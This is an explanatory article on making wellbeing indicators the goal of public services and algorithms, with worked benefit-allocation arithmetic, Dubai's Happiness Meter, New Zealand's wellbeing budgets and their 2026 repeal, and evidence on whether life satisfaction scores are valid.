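# Optimising public AI systems for measured wellbeing, and how it fails

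## What does it mean to tune a public service to measured wellbeing?

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. National statistics offices now measure it, mostly by asking people, and public agencies increasingly use software to decide who gets help, how much and how soon. To tune a public service to measured wellbeing is to make a wellbeing statistic the goal of these decisions and adjust them to raise it as far as possible. Benefits offices, clinics and housing departments have mostly followed a law or rulebook that lists conditions, and whoever meets them gets the benefit, whether or not it makes them happier.

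A wellbeing indicator is any statistic that stands for how well people's lives are going. Some indicators rest on self-reports, meaning what people say about their own state. The best known is the life satisfaction score. *Life satisfaction and sustainability* (Barrington-Leigh, 2021) quotes the standard international question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). Other indicators come from records, such as employment, household income, hospital admissions, convictions and air pollution near the home. All of these indicators are proxies, meaning measurable quantities used in place of what one actually cares about.

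Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. On the preference-satisfaction view, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Hedonists hold that only the balance of pleasure over pain counts. Objective-goods theories hold that certain things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, improve a life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. A life satisfaction score does not fit neatly into any of these theories. It records the respondent's judgement of their life, which one person may base on ambitions fulfilled and another on their mood over the past week.

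A procedural entitlement is a legal claim to a benefit, or to fair treatment by whoever decides on it (notice, reasons, a hearing, an appeal). The claim does not depend on how it affects an aggregate wellbeing score. A tenant with a right to a hearing before eviction keeps that right even if hearings make nobody more satisfied with life.

### Four uses of an indicator

A wellbeing indicator can enter a public service as any of the following:

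1. a statistic that people watch;
2. a weight in cost-benefit appraisal;
3. a performance target for officials;
4. the objective of an algorithm.

The mildest use of measured wellbeing is to monitor it. Britain's Office for National Statistics has included four wellbeing questions in its surveys since 2011, covering life satisfaction, happiness, anxiety and whether people feel their activities are worthwhile (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, *A Happy Choice*, 2019). Statistics Canada asks more than 90,000 residents a year about their life satisfaction. Respondents have little reason to distort their answers, because nothing happens to them as a result. A minister who dislikes the figures can start a programme or make a speech, but cannot easily tamper with the sample.

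In appraisal, the indicator begins to affect spending. Analysts estimate how far life satisfaction shifts when people lose a job, recover from an illness or live nearer to a park, and use the estimates to value the benefits of a policy. The British unit for this is the WELLBY, one point on the 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale for one person for one year. Wellbeing has been a valid aim in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging policies, since 2018. Under New Zealand's Wellbeing Budget, departments also assess their bids by effects on wellbeing, though the budget's categories are not derived from life satisfaction data. A department that wants funds has a motive to prefer estimates from the study with the biggest effect, but it still cannot influence the people whose answers went into that study, often years earlier and sometimes in another country.

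A target is a quantity that an official or a system gains by raising or lowering, and setting one affects the people whose answers are measured. Managers whose reputation depends on a satisfaction score also control how long customers queue, how staff treat them and perhaps when they see the rating screen. Some managers will improve the service, while others will find quicker ways to raise the score.

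An algorithm whose objective is a wellbeing indicator searches automatically for ways to raise it. The software compares many possible actions, keeps those associated with higher scores and repeats the process with new data. It does not distinguish the increases its designers hoped for from increases that come about in other ways. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once it becomes a target, applies to officials as well as to software, but fatigue, embarrassment and other duties limit how hard officials pursue the target.

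### One benefits office, two designs

Suppose a benefits office helps poor households by paying £8,000 a year to every household with an income below £10,000. A widower who earns £8,000 a year cleaning offices applies. The clerk checks his payslips, finds that he qualifies and starts the payments. Nobody asks how he feels about his life, and he would still qualify if he said he was perfectly content. If the clerk misreads a payslip and turns him down, the widower can ask why, produce the payslip and appeal. If twice as many households qualify next year, the bill doubles, and the government must find the money or persuade the legislature to change the rule.

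Now give the same office a fixed budget and a predictive model. For each applicant the model estimates two life satisfaction scores a year ahead, one with a given form of help and one without it. The difference is the treatment effect, the change that the help itself makes. The office divides this by the cost, ranks everyone by the result and works down the list until the money is gone. The ratio at which the money runs out becomes the cut-off, λ, and an applicant gets help only if

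(predicted score with help − predicted score without help) ÷ cost > λ.

Frijters and colleagues set out this arithmetic for choosing between policies. They do not apply it to single applicants, but a predictive model makes it easy to do so.

The imaginary office can start from their list of effects, compiled by Britain's What Works Centre for Wellbeing. In the British data, doubling a household's income adds 0.14 points of life satisfaction, going from work into unemployment subtracts 0.46, and going from depression to full mental health adds 0.71. The costs and success rates below are invented, and the calculation assumes that finding a job raises life satisfaction by as much as losing one lowers it.

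| Help on offer | Predicted rise in life satisfaction | Cost | Rise per £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that doubles an income of £8,000 | 0.14 | £8,000 | 0.018 |
| Coaching that puts one extra client in five into work | 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.09 | £1,000 | 0.09 |
| Therapy after which half the patients fully recover | 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.36 | £1,000 | 0.36 |

If the cut-off is 0.03 per £1,000, the widower gets no grant, though he might get therapy if he is depressed. His income stays the same, whereas under the old rule it would have doubled.

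The refusal also depends on a choice of study. Frijters and colleagues discuss Swedish research that compared 3,362 lottery winners with people who had entered the same lottery and lost. A 10% increase in lifetime income was associated with about 0.04 points more life satisfaction, which makes the effect of a doubling roughly 0.3. (A study of East Germany put it at 0.5.) With the Swedish figure, the grant yields nearly 0.04 per £1,000 and clears the cut-off. That figure is for lifetime income and the grant lasts one year, so an analyst could argue for either number. The widower's claim therefore depends partly on a disagreement among economists that he is in no position to join, whereas under the payments rule it depended on his payslips.

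In time the office would stop relying on published averages. It would ask the life satisfaction question of its clients some months after each decision, and of comparable people it had not helped, and retrain the model on the answers. One client's answer would then affect what later clients get. Because the scale stops at 10, an applicant who already answers 9 can gain at most one point, and so tends to rank low however poor he is.

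### The case for maximising

The predictive design looks harsh on the widower, but its defenders would point to the patients on the therapist's waiting list, who are competing with him for the money. The £8,000 that doubles his income would pay for eight courses of therapy. On the figures above, the therapy produces about 2.8 WELLBYs in the first year and the grant produces 0.14, a ratio of twenty to one. Those patients are as real as the widower, but a rule about household income leaves them out. On this view, an office that pays everyone who qualifies is constantly trading some people's welfare against other people's, under a rule that keeps it from seeing how much each side gains or loses.

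In the studies that Frijters and colleagues use, a given sum generally adds more life satisfaction for poorer people, because life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income adds about the same amount. The same £8,000 paid to a household on £80,000 would add only about 0.02 points, a seventh of what it adds for the widower. Conventional cost-benefit analysis has trouble here, because it measures benefits by what people would pay for them, and a pound means much less to a wealthy person. Frijters and colleagues accept that a government may want to go further and give extra weight to people who are miserable now, and they suggest asking the public how much.

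They also expect the priorities of government to change. In British survey data, diagnosed depression or anxiety made up 46% of the explained variation in adults' life satisfaction, against 10% for income per head. But all the factors together explained only 19% of the variation, so mental illness accounts for something under a tenth of the whole. A large share of the variation also does not show that spending money on a problem will reduce it, so the case for therapy needs the clinical trials that Frijters and colleagues cite as well. If their reading is right, governments have spent decades managing income when mental illness has more influence on life satisfaction.

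Frijters and colleagues argue that a wellbeing score doesn't have to be perfect before anyone acts on it. They point to the history of the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the unit in which health economists combine length of life with state of health. Health services adopted crude early versions, critics attacked them, better versions followed, and new treatments now have to be shown to be worthwhile. Frijters and colleagues want the same process for life satisfaction. They propose a public list of the best current estimate for each effect, naming the study behind it, so that anyone who objects has to offer a better estimate. They acknowledge that people can lie about their satisfaction, that questionnaire design can influence the answers, and that individual scores are so volatile that precise estimates require large samples. Someone else, probably a carer, would have to supply the score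 for young children and people with severe dementia.

Barrington-Leigh starts instead from the failings of the indices that governments and international bodies already publish. The index for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, for example, adds up 100 numbers and weights them equally, with no defensible reason for doing so. Barrington-Leigh proposes deriving weights from life satisfaction data, arguing that respondents are the sole experts on how their own circumstances feel, even though they are poor judges of how a hypothetical change would affect them. With enough respondents in enough different circumstances, regression analysis can estimate how much each circumstance matters. The resulting weights would go into a public *Database of Happiness Coefficients*, open to correction and maintained, at least at first, by scientists and civil society. Departments would forecast the effects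 of their policies on jobs, schooling or health as they do now, then use the database to convert those forecasts into life satisfaction. A housing ministry could then take credit for the hospital visits its houses prevent, which separate budgets record as another department's saving.

Taken to its full extent, the proposal is to set whole government budgets, and in principle the level of taxation, to maximise life satisfaction. Frijters and colleagues take the total budget as given by politics and ask only how to spend it, which Barrington-Leigh considers too timid. What to maximise remains a political choice. A government could aim at the average score, which Barrington-Leigh considers as narrow as aiming at GDP, or at a measure that favours people with the lowest scores.

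Barrington-Leigh argues that society should maximise life satisfaction within physical limits, set as precautionary caps on extraction and pollution. The idea of calculating the best path for soil erosion, groundwater or fossil fuels over the generations is "a mirage", Barrington-Leigh writes, because nobody can predict the consequences well enough to include them. These limits are ecological, and Barrington-Leigh does not discuss benefit claimants, but the same structure leaves room for other limits, and a legal right could be one of them.

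Both proposals concern how analysts, who work slowly and in public, choose policies. The argument for giving a machine the objective comes from designers. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) deals mostly with commercial systems such as Netflix, Instagram and ChatGPT. It starts from the complaint that software companies optimise what is easy to count, such as hours spent on a platform, and overlook the harm. Wellbeing seems a better objective because of its "rich meaning and inherent measurability". It covers most of what people fear from AI, from isolation to inequality, and psychologists have spent decades learning to measure it. The paper also cites Sam Harris's stronger view that fairness, transparency and accountability matter only because they contribute to wellbeing, so a system that maximised wellbeing would deliver as much of each as was worth having.

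If that is true, a benefits office has no reason to honour procedural entitlements apart from their effect on wellbeing, and an appeal is worth holding only when it raises wellbeing. The view is contested, and van der Maden and colleagues report it without basing their proposal on it. They recommend a loop in which designers model what wellbeing consists of in a given setting, find a way to measure it there, change the system, measure again, and keep checking that the goal is still right. They want the people affected to help revise the measures, which makes the loop much less mechanical than the imaginary office's model.

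### Dubai's Happiness Meter

Dubai has been collecting reported happiness from users of its public services since 2015, when Smart Dubai, the office then in charge of the emirate's digital services, launched the Happiness Meter. The meter was part of a plan to make Dubai "the happiest city on earth". *Smart Dubai Happiness Meter in Dubai, United Arab Emirates* (Geray, 2019) describes it from inside Smart Dubai. After dealing with an agency at a counter, at a kiosk, on a website or in an app, the customer picks one of three faces (happy, neutral or unhappy). The system records the choice together with the agency, service, channel and time. Customers can also add a comment or rate particular things, such as the speed of delivery or the professionalism of the staff.

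The scheme began with a handful of agencies and only online. Within about a year it covered more than 50 government bodies, and it then expanded to service counters and private companies. By the end of 2018 Smart Dubai had gathered 22.5 million votes from more than 4,400 points of contact, and the citywide happiness rating for that year was 90%. The city's leaders can follow the results for each counter live on a phone and step in where they see fit.

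The official accounts conflict on whether this makes the Meter a target. Geray counts "healthy competition" among its benefits and describes an incentive for agencies to improve their relative rankings. In *Happiness Meter*, Digital Dubai, the agency now responsible, denies any intention to create competition and explains that participating organisations see one another's results without the names. This may not reassure managers much, because their superiors can still identify them. According to Dubai's Happiness Portal, regular reports on the meters go to the Executive Council, the emirate's governing body, and Geray makes clear that the leadership can break the results down by agency.

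The Customer Happiness Index, which is based on a separate survey instead of the three faces, is almost certainly a target. After the 2019 round, which surveyed 24,000 people, Dubai's crown prince gave agencies that had scored below average two weeks to submit development plans, according to Dubai Media Incorporated's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews results of 2019 Government of Dubai Customer Happiness*. The average was 85.2%. Khaleej Times' *Dewa powers to top of Dubai happiness index* lists the electricity and water authority first with 90.1% and the Public Prosecution last with 77.8%. That order is not very surprising, because people are pleased to have power, while a prosecutor who does the job well will still disappoint a fair number of the people who deal with the office. The index ranks both agencies on one scale, and the order to agencies below the average left prosecutors to work out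 how they could raise their score.

The scores have gone up since. Digital Dubai gives 96% for the Meter in 2023, and Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves results of 2024 Dubai Government Customer and Employee* gives 93.8% for the survey index. Services may well have improved, but the rise could also come from a change in who votes, or from staff learning when to point a customer to the screen. Readers cannot tell which from the published totals. The practice continues. The United Arab Emirates also awards stars to government service centres for customer experience, and in November 2026 one received seven, as The National reported in *Sheikh Mohammed reveals UAE government service ratings with one awarded seven stars* (2026).

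Dubai is therefore good evidence that a government will hold its officials accountable for reported happiness. It is much weaker evidence about life satisfaction, because the three faces record how a transaction went. Someone with a miserable life can still press the happy face after a quick and courteous refusal. Geray mentions machine learning only as a way to find which features of a service go with happy votes, and describes managers and leaders as the ones who act on the results, so Dubai is not a case of algorithmic optimisation either.

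### Algorithms trained on wellbeing

Watching, appraisal and official targets all exist in practice, though Dubai's targets concern satisfaction with services. Direct training on life satisfaction is so far a proposal, and no public AI system that works this way has come to light. Van der Maden and colleagues note a lack of examples and of established methods for putting wellbeing at the centre of AI design. Their closest cases are private ones, Facebook's measure of "meaningful social interactions" and YouTube's measures of viewer satisfaction. Neither is a life satisfaction score, and they repeat the criticism that both companies went ahead without consulting the people affected. The effects on users' wider lives remain unclear.

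Tuning a service to wellbeing is difficult partly for practical reasons. Companies train their systems on behaviour, such as clicks and viewing time, because that data arrives constantly and is free to collect. Wellbeing has to be measured by asking people, and few want to fill in a questionnaire every time they open an app. A recommendation system can also adjust itself within hours, while a person's wellbeing may take months to change, and for reasons unrelated to the system. A benefits office would be somewhat better placed, since it deals with fewer people, knows them by name and can write to them a year later. However, those people depend on the office for money, which might affect their answers.

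## What did New Zealand's wellbeing framework change in practice?

From 2018, New Zealand's government tried to plan national spending around wellbeing indicators. The OECD (2019), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that reviews its members' economic policies, considered the attempt much more comprehensive than those of France, Italy and Sweden. The government used the indicators for monitoring and appraisal, and people made every decision. The case is therefore good evidence of what happens when officials must consult wellbeing indicators but can overrule them, though it offers little evidence about algorithms. Departments changed how they asked for money and the Treasury published more about how people live, but most of the money seems to have gone where it would have gone anyway.

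### Domains, capitals and a dashboard

The Living Standards Framework began inside the Treasury. *New Zealand's "Well-Being Budget"* (Huang, de Renzio and McCullough, 2020) traces it to a 2009 outside review, which found that the Treasury had no explicit way to relate policy options to one another or consider who gained and lost. Staff published a first version in 2011, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, who judges a life by what the person is able to do and be. The government allowed the work but did not fund it, according to *Wellbeing and Policy in New Zealand* (Weijers, 2024). At that stage the framework was mainly a reminder to analysts that people care about more than income.

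The 2018 version divides present wellbeing into twelve domains, including income and consumption, health, housing, safety, time use and cultural identity. The subjective wellbeing domain, which covers self-reports such as life satisfaction, was new in this version. Four capitals represent future wellbeing: natural, human, social, and financial and physical. If a country felled its forests, analysts using the framework would record higher incomes now and a loss of natural capital. The framework does not specify how to weigh one against the other, so they could not say whether the country was better off overall. It also sets no targets.

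In December 2018 the Treasury published a dashboard of indicators for the domains and capitals. The OECD counted 55 indicators and Huang and colleagues counted 61, and by 2023 there were more than 100. Users could compare results across groups of people, over time and with other countries. The Treasury chose slow-moving indicators to track long-term change. New data were also infrequent, since the main social survey ran every two years and the census every five, and the last survey of how people spend their time dated from 2009/10. A minister could not use the dashboard to find out whether last year's budget had worked, and a system that adjusted itself to these figures would have had almost no data to learn from.

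Keeping the domains separate had one clear advantage. Pacific people in New Zealand reported high subjective wellbeing and strong social connections, but they did badly on housing and income. The dashboard still showed their housing as a problem, whereas a government guided by self-reports alone might have concluded that they needed little. But the dashboard could not show whether their housing should come before, say, teenagers' mental health.

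Many public servants distrusted self-reports. Weijers reports that economists tended to doubt they were valid, while social workers worried that the government would use them to find ways to mollify poor people without giving them more resources or respect. That misuse is the main danger of tuning a service to life satisfaction. New Zealand largely avoided it because self-reports made up only one of the framework's twelve domains, and the framework was a tool for Treasury analysts. There was no reason for benefits clerks to consult it, or to build it into the software that now makes some benefit decisions.

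The Treasury later added a companion framework, He Ara Waiora ("a pathway towards wellbeing"), which it developed with a group of Māori experts. The OECD's *New Zealand's Living Standards Framework and He Ara Waiora Framework* explains that it covers both the ends that matter most in Māori ideas of living well and the means, tikanga, which are the values or principles that help people reach those ends. Analysts can therefore use it to assess how the government treats people as well as the outcomes people get, though it gives nobody a right to a hearing or an appeal. Agencies began using He Ara Waiora alongside the older framework in Budget 2021. Weijers points out that combining frameworks in this way requires guidance on what to do when they conflict.

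### CBAx, the Treasury's calculator

Analysts needed a common unit to compare a gain in one domain with a loss in another. Since 2015, the Treasury had offered CBAx, a cost-benefit spreadsheet that expresses effects in dollars. An analyst enters whom a policy will affect, how strongly and for how long, and chooses a dollar value for each effect. The spreadsheet then calculates a total over 50 years. The Treasury supplies more than 200 values, from the cost of a visit to a doctor to the social cost of a death on the road. About 60 of the values available for Budget 2019 came from life satisfaction data. The Treasury had licensed these from the Australian Social Value Bank in 2017 and adjusted them to New Zealand incomes.

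To calculate values of this kind, researchers estimate how far an event lowers life satisfaction and how far extra income raises it, then work out how much income would make up for the event. In the British figures listed by Frijters and colleagues, unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points and a doubling of income raises it by 0.14, so it would take about 3.3 doublings, or nearly a tenfold rise, to compensate. For someone on £20,000 a year, that is an extra £175,000 a year. If a doubling adds 0.3 points instead, as the Swedish lottery study suggests, the extra income needed drops to about £38,000 a year. In the spreadsheet, such a value looks as solid as the price of a doctor's appointment, but it can change more than fourfold depending on which study is used.

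The discount rate, which shrinks future benefits, can matter just as much over 50 years. A benefit of $1,000 in 50 years counts as $87 today at the official rate of 5%, and $372 at the alternative rate of 2%. Weijers cites an analysis which found that the lower rate would have made very little difference to the final results, but argues that the government should reconsider the rate because of the risk of irreversible environmental damage.

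CBAx was optional for departments in Budget 2019, though the Treasury had updated it so that users could link each effect to a wellbeing domain. The OECD also describes a 2018 evaluation by the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, which found that analysis had improved a good deal since the tool was introduced. The evaluators doubted that using it was worth the effort for small proposals, or for those that politicians were likely to decide on other grounds.

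### From twelve priorities to five

New Zealand Treasury (2018) set out the government's plan to use the framework to "inform" its investment and funding decisions, wording that left ministers a lot of discretion. Treasury officials first drew up a list of twelve candidate priorities from the framework and other agencies' advice. Indicators probably had their greatest influence at this stage. They showed, for example, that Māori were more likely than other New Zealanders to have poor outcomes in each of the twelve domains, and that the suicide rate among 15- to 19-year-olds was more than three times the OECD average. Some of this was already known, since the social development ministry had published a set of wellbeing indicators in 2001.

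The Treasury then consulted science advisers and the heads of departments, after which ministers cut the list to seven and the full Cabinet cut it to five:

- the transition to a low-emissions economy;
- innovation and opportunity in the digital age;
- Māori and Pacific incomes, skills and opportunities;
- child poverty and child wellbeing, including family violence;
- mental health, with a special focus on people under 24.

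The finance minister, Grant Robertson, said the five priorities were chosen using the framework, expert evidence and collaboration between agencies and ministers, according to Scoop's *Wellbeing of New Zealanders at the heart of Budget priorities*. But the framework does not weight its twelve domains, so ministers could not have calculated the priorities from it and had to use their own judgement. The Conversation's *New Zealand's well-being approach to budget is not new* found it unclear how Robertson had arrived at the five, although the Treasury has since released much of its advice.

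Victoria University of Wellington's *Living Standards Framework dashboard* (2018) noted that housing was not one of the government's five priorities, even though the government had announced that evidence on housing "strongly influenced" them. The OECD's comparison put housing affordability among the problems needing urgent action. The government answered that better housing would help deliver the five priorities. That may well be true, but ministers could have said the same of almost any domain they wanted to leave out.

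Even readers who accepted the data drew different conclusions from it. Victoria University saw support in the dashboard especially for the last three priorities. The OECD, using international comparisons, also saw support for the first two, citing New Zealand's high greenhouse gas emissions per head and its need for more research and development. Indicators that can support such a wide range of choices are useful for little more than ruling out very eccentric priorities. The public had little influence either. Departments were already preparing bids when a parliamentary committee invited comments, and the committee summarised the 66 submissions in a single sentence.

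### Bidding for the money

A department could qualify for money for something new in four ways. It could show that the proposal served one of the five priorities or explain it in terms of the framework. Even if the proposal was not good for wellbeing, the department could qualify by showing that the cost was largely unavoidable or by pointing to a promise in the coalition agreements.

The bid form asked for a wellbeing analysis. Suppose a department wanted to put counsellors in secondary schools. It would name health as the main domain affected and up to three others, perhaps including subjective wellbeing. It would then describe which pupils would benefit, how much, when and on what evidence, and state whether each of the four capitals would increase, decrease or stay the same. This is useful because it makes officials explain how the money would change people's lives. But a department that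 wanted a patrol ship could complete the same form with safety as its main domain. Officials did analyse defence spending as a contribution to wellbeing, and The Conversation warned that the framework could become nonsense if stretched too far.

Treasury officials found rigorous analysis in some proposals and little or none in others. They used the framework, along with the government's other criteria, to recommend which bids ministers should accept. Huang and colleagues conclude that the pressure from these recommendations affected which proposals got into the budget, so the framework influenced some decisions. It also gave departments a reason to describe their plans in the language of wellbeing. Departments couldn't get more money by changing how people answered the surveys, so the answers remained as trustworthy as before.

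All this applied only to new spending, which the OECD put at about 4% of core government expenditure. To reach the rest, the government told each minister to find 1% of existing spending that did little for wellbeing or had low priority. Several failed. Ministers eventually offered more than $2 billion, mostly unspent money and accounting adjustments, and the Cabinet redirected about $700 million. Promises made before the budget also limited taxes and debt. A working group on tax applied both the Living Standards Framework and He Ara Waiora, but the government rejected its main recommendations and gave little wellbeing analysis to justify the decision. Labour, the largest party in government, had promised not to introduce new taxes in its first term.

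Ministers accepted a tighter rule for child poverty, the only one of the five priorities that came with targets. The Child Poverty Reduction Act 2018 required them to set three-year and ten-year targets for reducing poverty rates and to report the rates with every budget. A poverty rate depends on what households have to live on, so it does not fall when families lower their expectations.

Derek Gill, writing in New Zealand's *Public Sector Journal* in 2024, saw no appreciable difference in the major budget decisions, apart from a few small programmes. His judgement is hard to test, because nobody knows what budget the same ministers would have written without the framework. But it fits the rest of the record, since the framework had little influence over existing spending and none over taxes. The same five priorities, with minor changes, lasted for four wellbeing budgets, although the government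 suspended them for a time in 2020 to deal with the pandemic. This continuity may reflect the long-term nature of the problems, but it is also what one would expect if the indicators had little influence once ministers had chosen their priorities.

### What happened to mental health?

Strong evidence supported making mental health a priority. It included the teenage suicide rate and a rise in the rate of serious injuries from self-harm, from 3.1 to 5.3 per 100,000 people between 2006 and 2017. People in the poorest neighbourhoods were also nearly three times as likely to report recent psychological distress as people in the richest. Budget 2019 committed $1.9 billion to mental health.

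In *Delivering Wellbeing*, Crampton (2019) immediately asked how anyone would know whether the money had helped. Crampton works at the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank funded mainly by large businesses, which has been sceptical of the wellbeing approach throughout. Still, the question was fair, because the budget gave few details of how the government would evaluate its programmes, and Crampton found little resembling cost-benefit analysis for the large items. Funding for Statistics New Zealand, which holds the data that evaluators would need, was frozen. Huang and colleagues report that some experts and campaigners thought the budget was better on mental health than earlier ones, and note that it paid for training and supervising staff, which takes years to produce any benefit.

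According to a 2022 government report quoted by Weijers, about 28% of secondary school pupils were distressed enough to be at risk of serious mental illness. One in ten had attempted suicide in the previous year. Distress among young people had been rising since 2016, with an especially marked rise in 2021.

This does not prove that the $1.9 billion was wasted. The pandemic came in between, new counsellors take time to train, and young people might have been worse off without the money. To measure the effect of the new services, evaluators would have to compare people who received them with similar people who did not, for instance in districts where the services opened later. The Conversation's *Australia's wellbeing budget* concluded after four wellbeing budgets that it was not yet apparent what they had achieved, and described this as unsurprising for problems of this kind. Weijers counts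 it as a success that official wellbeing reporting drew attention to young people's distress. That is a real benefit of monitoring, but much smaller than what the government promised in the 2019 budget.

### The law of 2020 and its repeal

In 2020 parliament wrote the wellbeing approach into the Public Finance Act, the law that governs how ministers plan and account for public spending. From then on the finance minister had to state the wellbeing objectives that would guide each budget, explain how those objectives would support long-term wellbeing, and report afterwards how they had guided decisions. The Treasury had to publish a report on the state of wellbeing at least every four years.

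The duties were easy to satisfy. The objectives had to concern social, economic, environmental or cultural wellbeing, or anything else the government believed would support wellbeing in the long term. Ministers did not break the law if an indicator got worse. In 2024 Nicola Willis, the finance minister in a new centre-right government, complied by listing the government's general goals and adding, "These goals are also the Government's wellbeing objectives".

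The Treasury published its first wellbeing report, *Te Tai Waiora*, in 2022, with twelve background papers on subjects such as equality, social cohesion and the wellbeing of Māori and Pacific people. The report gave the public an account of how the country was doing that did not depend on ministers' approval. It described wellbeing analysis as "economics done well". The Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) recommended that parliament abolish both the report and the duty to state wellbeing objectives.

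The Treasury gave several reasons for preferring repeal. The wellbeing objectives duplicated other priorities that the minister already had to announce, and readers could hardly tell them apart. It was unclear whether the duties had achieved their purpose, a point on which the Treasury quoted Gill. The wellbeing report took staff away from economic and fiscal work and partly repeated what other departments published. The Treasury also considered making the duties stricter, by defining wellbeing and requiring objectives that people could hold a government to. It expected this to make governments more accountable but warned that it could add complexity. Stricter duties scored the same as repeal for transparency and better for consistency. The Treasury still preferred repeal because stricter duties would restrict governments more, which would make later governments more likely to scrap them.

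Most people who responded to a 2018 consultation had supported putting wellbeing objectives into law. This time the Treasury consulted only within government, and its own review panel found that it had not met the standard for consultation.

Inside Government's *New fiscal accountability legislation passed in Parliament* (2026) quotes Willis as saying that the Treasury should concentrate on economic and fiscal advice rather than "hazy feel-good ideas". On this view, a government improves wellbeing through a strong economy and better public services.

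In the New Zealand Initiative's *Submission on the Public Finance Amendment Bill*, Clark (2025) argues that when there are many indicators and no weights, a minister can justify any policy by citing the dimension it improves and ignoring those it makes worse. The 2019 bid forms support this argument. It applies much less to a single measure of life satisfaction, which would put all effects on one scale, as does the cost-benefit analysis Clark prefers. Barrington-Leigh makes a similar criticism of unweighted indices and proposes using life satisfaction instead. Clark also lists outcomes that worsened after 2017, including housing affordability and school attendance, but this is weak evidence against wellbeing budgets because the pandemic and the inflation that followed could also explain the declines.

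Groups that work with disadvantaged people opposed the repeal. In *NZ Parliament Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025), the disability organisation DPA said it feared that budgets would give disabled people's needs even less attention. The government was also planning to end the five-yearly census, and with it the household disability survey, so disabled people were likely to disappear from some statistics altogether. Writing for a council of Christian social services that represents more than 100 organisations, Sudden and Campbell argued in *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025) that the public would find it harder to see how spending affects Māori, Pacific people, disabled people and those on low incomes. Both groups thought the repeal fitted poorly with the government's "social investment" policy, under which agencies use data to decide where help will do most good. They argued more from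 the loss of information and scrutiny than from any budget decision that the duties had changed. They were right about information, and the Treasury acknowledged that the public might have less of it.

In 2026, the year the Treasury's second wellbeing report would have been due, the New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* removed the wellbeing duties and deleted the words "and wellbeing" from a heading in the old act. It received assent on 2 April and took effect on 1 July. Governments may still set wellbeing objectives, and the Treasury may still use its framework, but the law no longer requires either.

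The general election of November 2026 has not yet produced a government that can state its plans. Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported that the coalition won 65 seats, one short of a majority, and needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power. In late November, Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a deal unlikely before the new year. Oliver's *Luxon appoints Luxon as caretaker finance minister (among other appointments)* (2026) reports that Willis is leaving office and that the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, is taking over finance as a caretaker who cannot change policy. Bringing the duties back would take a new act of parliament. Luxon's National Party, whose finance minister championed the repeal, is the largest party in the talks.

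### Looser and tighter versions abroad

The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance gives officials a single monetary value for wellbeing, rather than a list of indicators like New Zealand's. It values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The course of therapy in the imaginary benefits office, which yields 0.36 WELLBYs for £1,000, would therefore bring benefits worth about £4,700. An analyst who uses the guidance cannot quietly omit harmful effects, because all effects enter the same sum. A minister may still choose a project with a lower return, so the indicator constrains the analysis more than the decision.

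In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 sets seven national goals and requires public bodies, including councils, health boards and ministers, to adopt wellbeing objectives and take all reasonable steps to meet them. A commissioner monitors their progress and can make recommendations. In 2019, the OECD reported that Wales had 46 national indicators and was consulting on about a dozen milestones with target levels. The Welsh duties go further than New Zealand's did because public bodies must act on their objectives as well as announce them, although a body that takes all reasonable steps complies with the law even if its indicators worsen.

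Bhutan went furthest in tying policy approval to a score. Its Gross National Happiness Commission had a panel of officials rate draft policies on some two dozen criteria, including income security, corruption, pollution and stress. The scale ran from 1 for a harmful effect to 4 for a good one, with 3 as neutral. A draft that averaged less than 3 went back to the ministry that had proposed it. Neither New Zealand's bid forms nor Britain's guidance contains a comparable requirement. But the scores were officials' forecasts, so a draft could pass whether or not citizens later reported better lives.

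## Do life satisfaction scores measure how well people's lives are going?

Life satisfaction scores do give information about how well people's lives are going, but with a good deal of noise. Averaged over thousands of people, they vary with health, work and income much as one would expect. A single score is a much less reliable guide to one person's life, which is a problem for a service that uses scores to decide who gets help.

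### Evidence that the scores mean something

The simplest way to test a measure is to use it twice on the same people. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.59 between people's first and second answers. Random answers would give a correlation of 0, while 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. The result is usually taken to mean that about 59% of the variation in scores reflects something that lasts from one interview to the next, and that the rest comes from passing moods, the wish to make a good impression and other influences that have little to do with life as a whole.

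The lasting part depends somewhat on circumstances. In surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States, Oparina and colleagues found that standard facts such as age, income, work, marriage and health explained 10% to 13% of the variation in scores. Leaving out health cut that figure by about a quarter. Unemployment is also clearly associated with low scores. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, averaged the results of nine studies and put the difference at 0.39 standard deviations. A standard deviation, which measures spread, is roughly two points on a 0 to 10 scale, so the difference is around 0.8 points. Frijters and colleagues list a smaller difference for Britain, 0.46 points, in the same direction. Both differences are large by the standards of this research.

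People also act on what they report. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite work from 2022 by Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald on satisfaction with jobs, housing and health. The less satisfied people were with a job or a home, the more likely they were to leave it later, and each point on the scale made roughly the same difference. This is probably the best evidence that the scores are meaningful, because leaving a job is a much bigger step than ticking a box. But it covers only one part of life at a time, and the evidence for overall life satisfaction scores is less direct.

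The evidence shows that the answers are not arbitrary, but a score could pass all of these tests and still measure something narrower than wellbeing, such as how people think they compare with their neighbours. Where health is also self-reported, a gloomy person may give low ratings to both their health and their life, which would make the link between the two look stronger than it is.

### Can a different spacing reverse the averages?

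Someone who answers 8 is presumably more satisfied than when they answered 6, but the step from 6 to 8 may not be as big an improvement as the step from 2 to 4. Averaging the scores treats the two steps as equal, and this assumption can determine which of two groups appears more satisfied.

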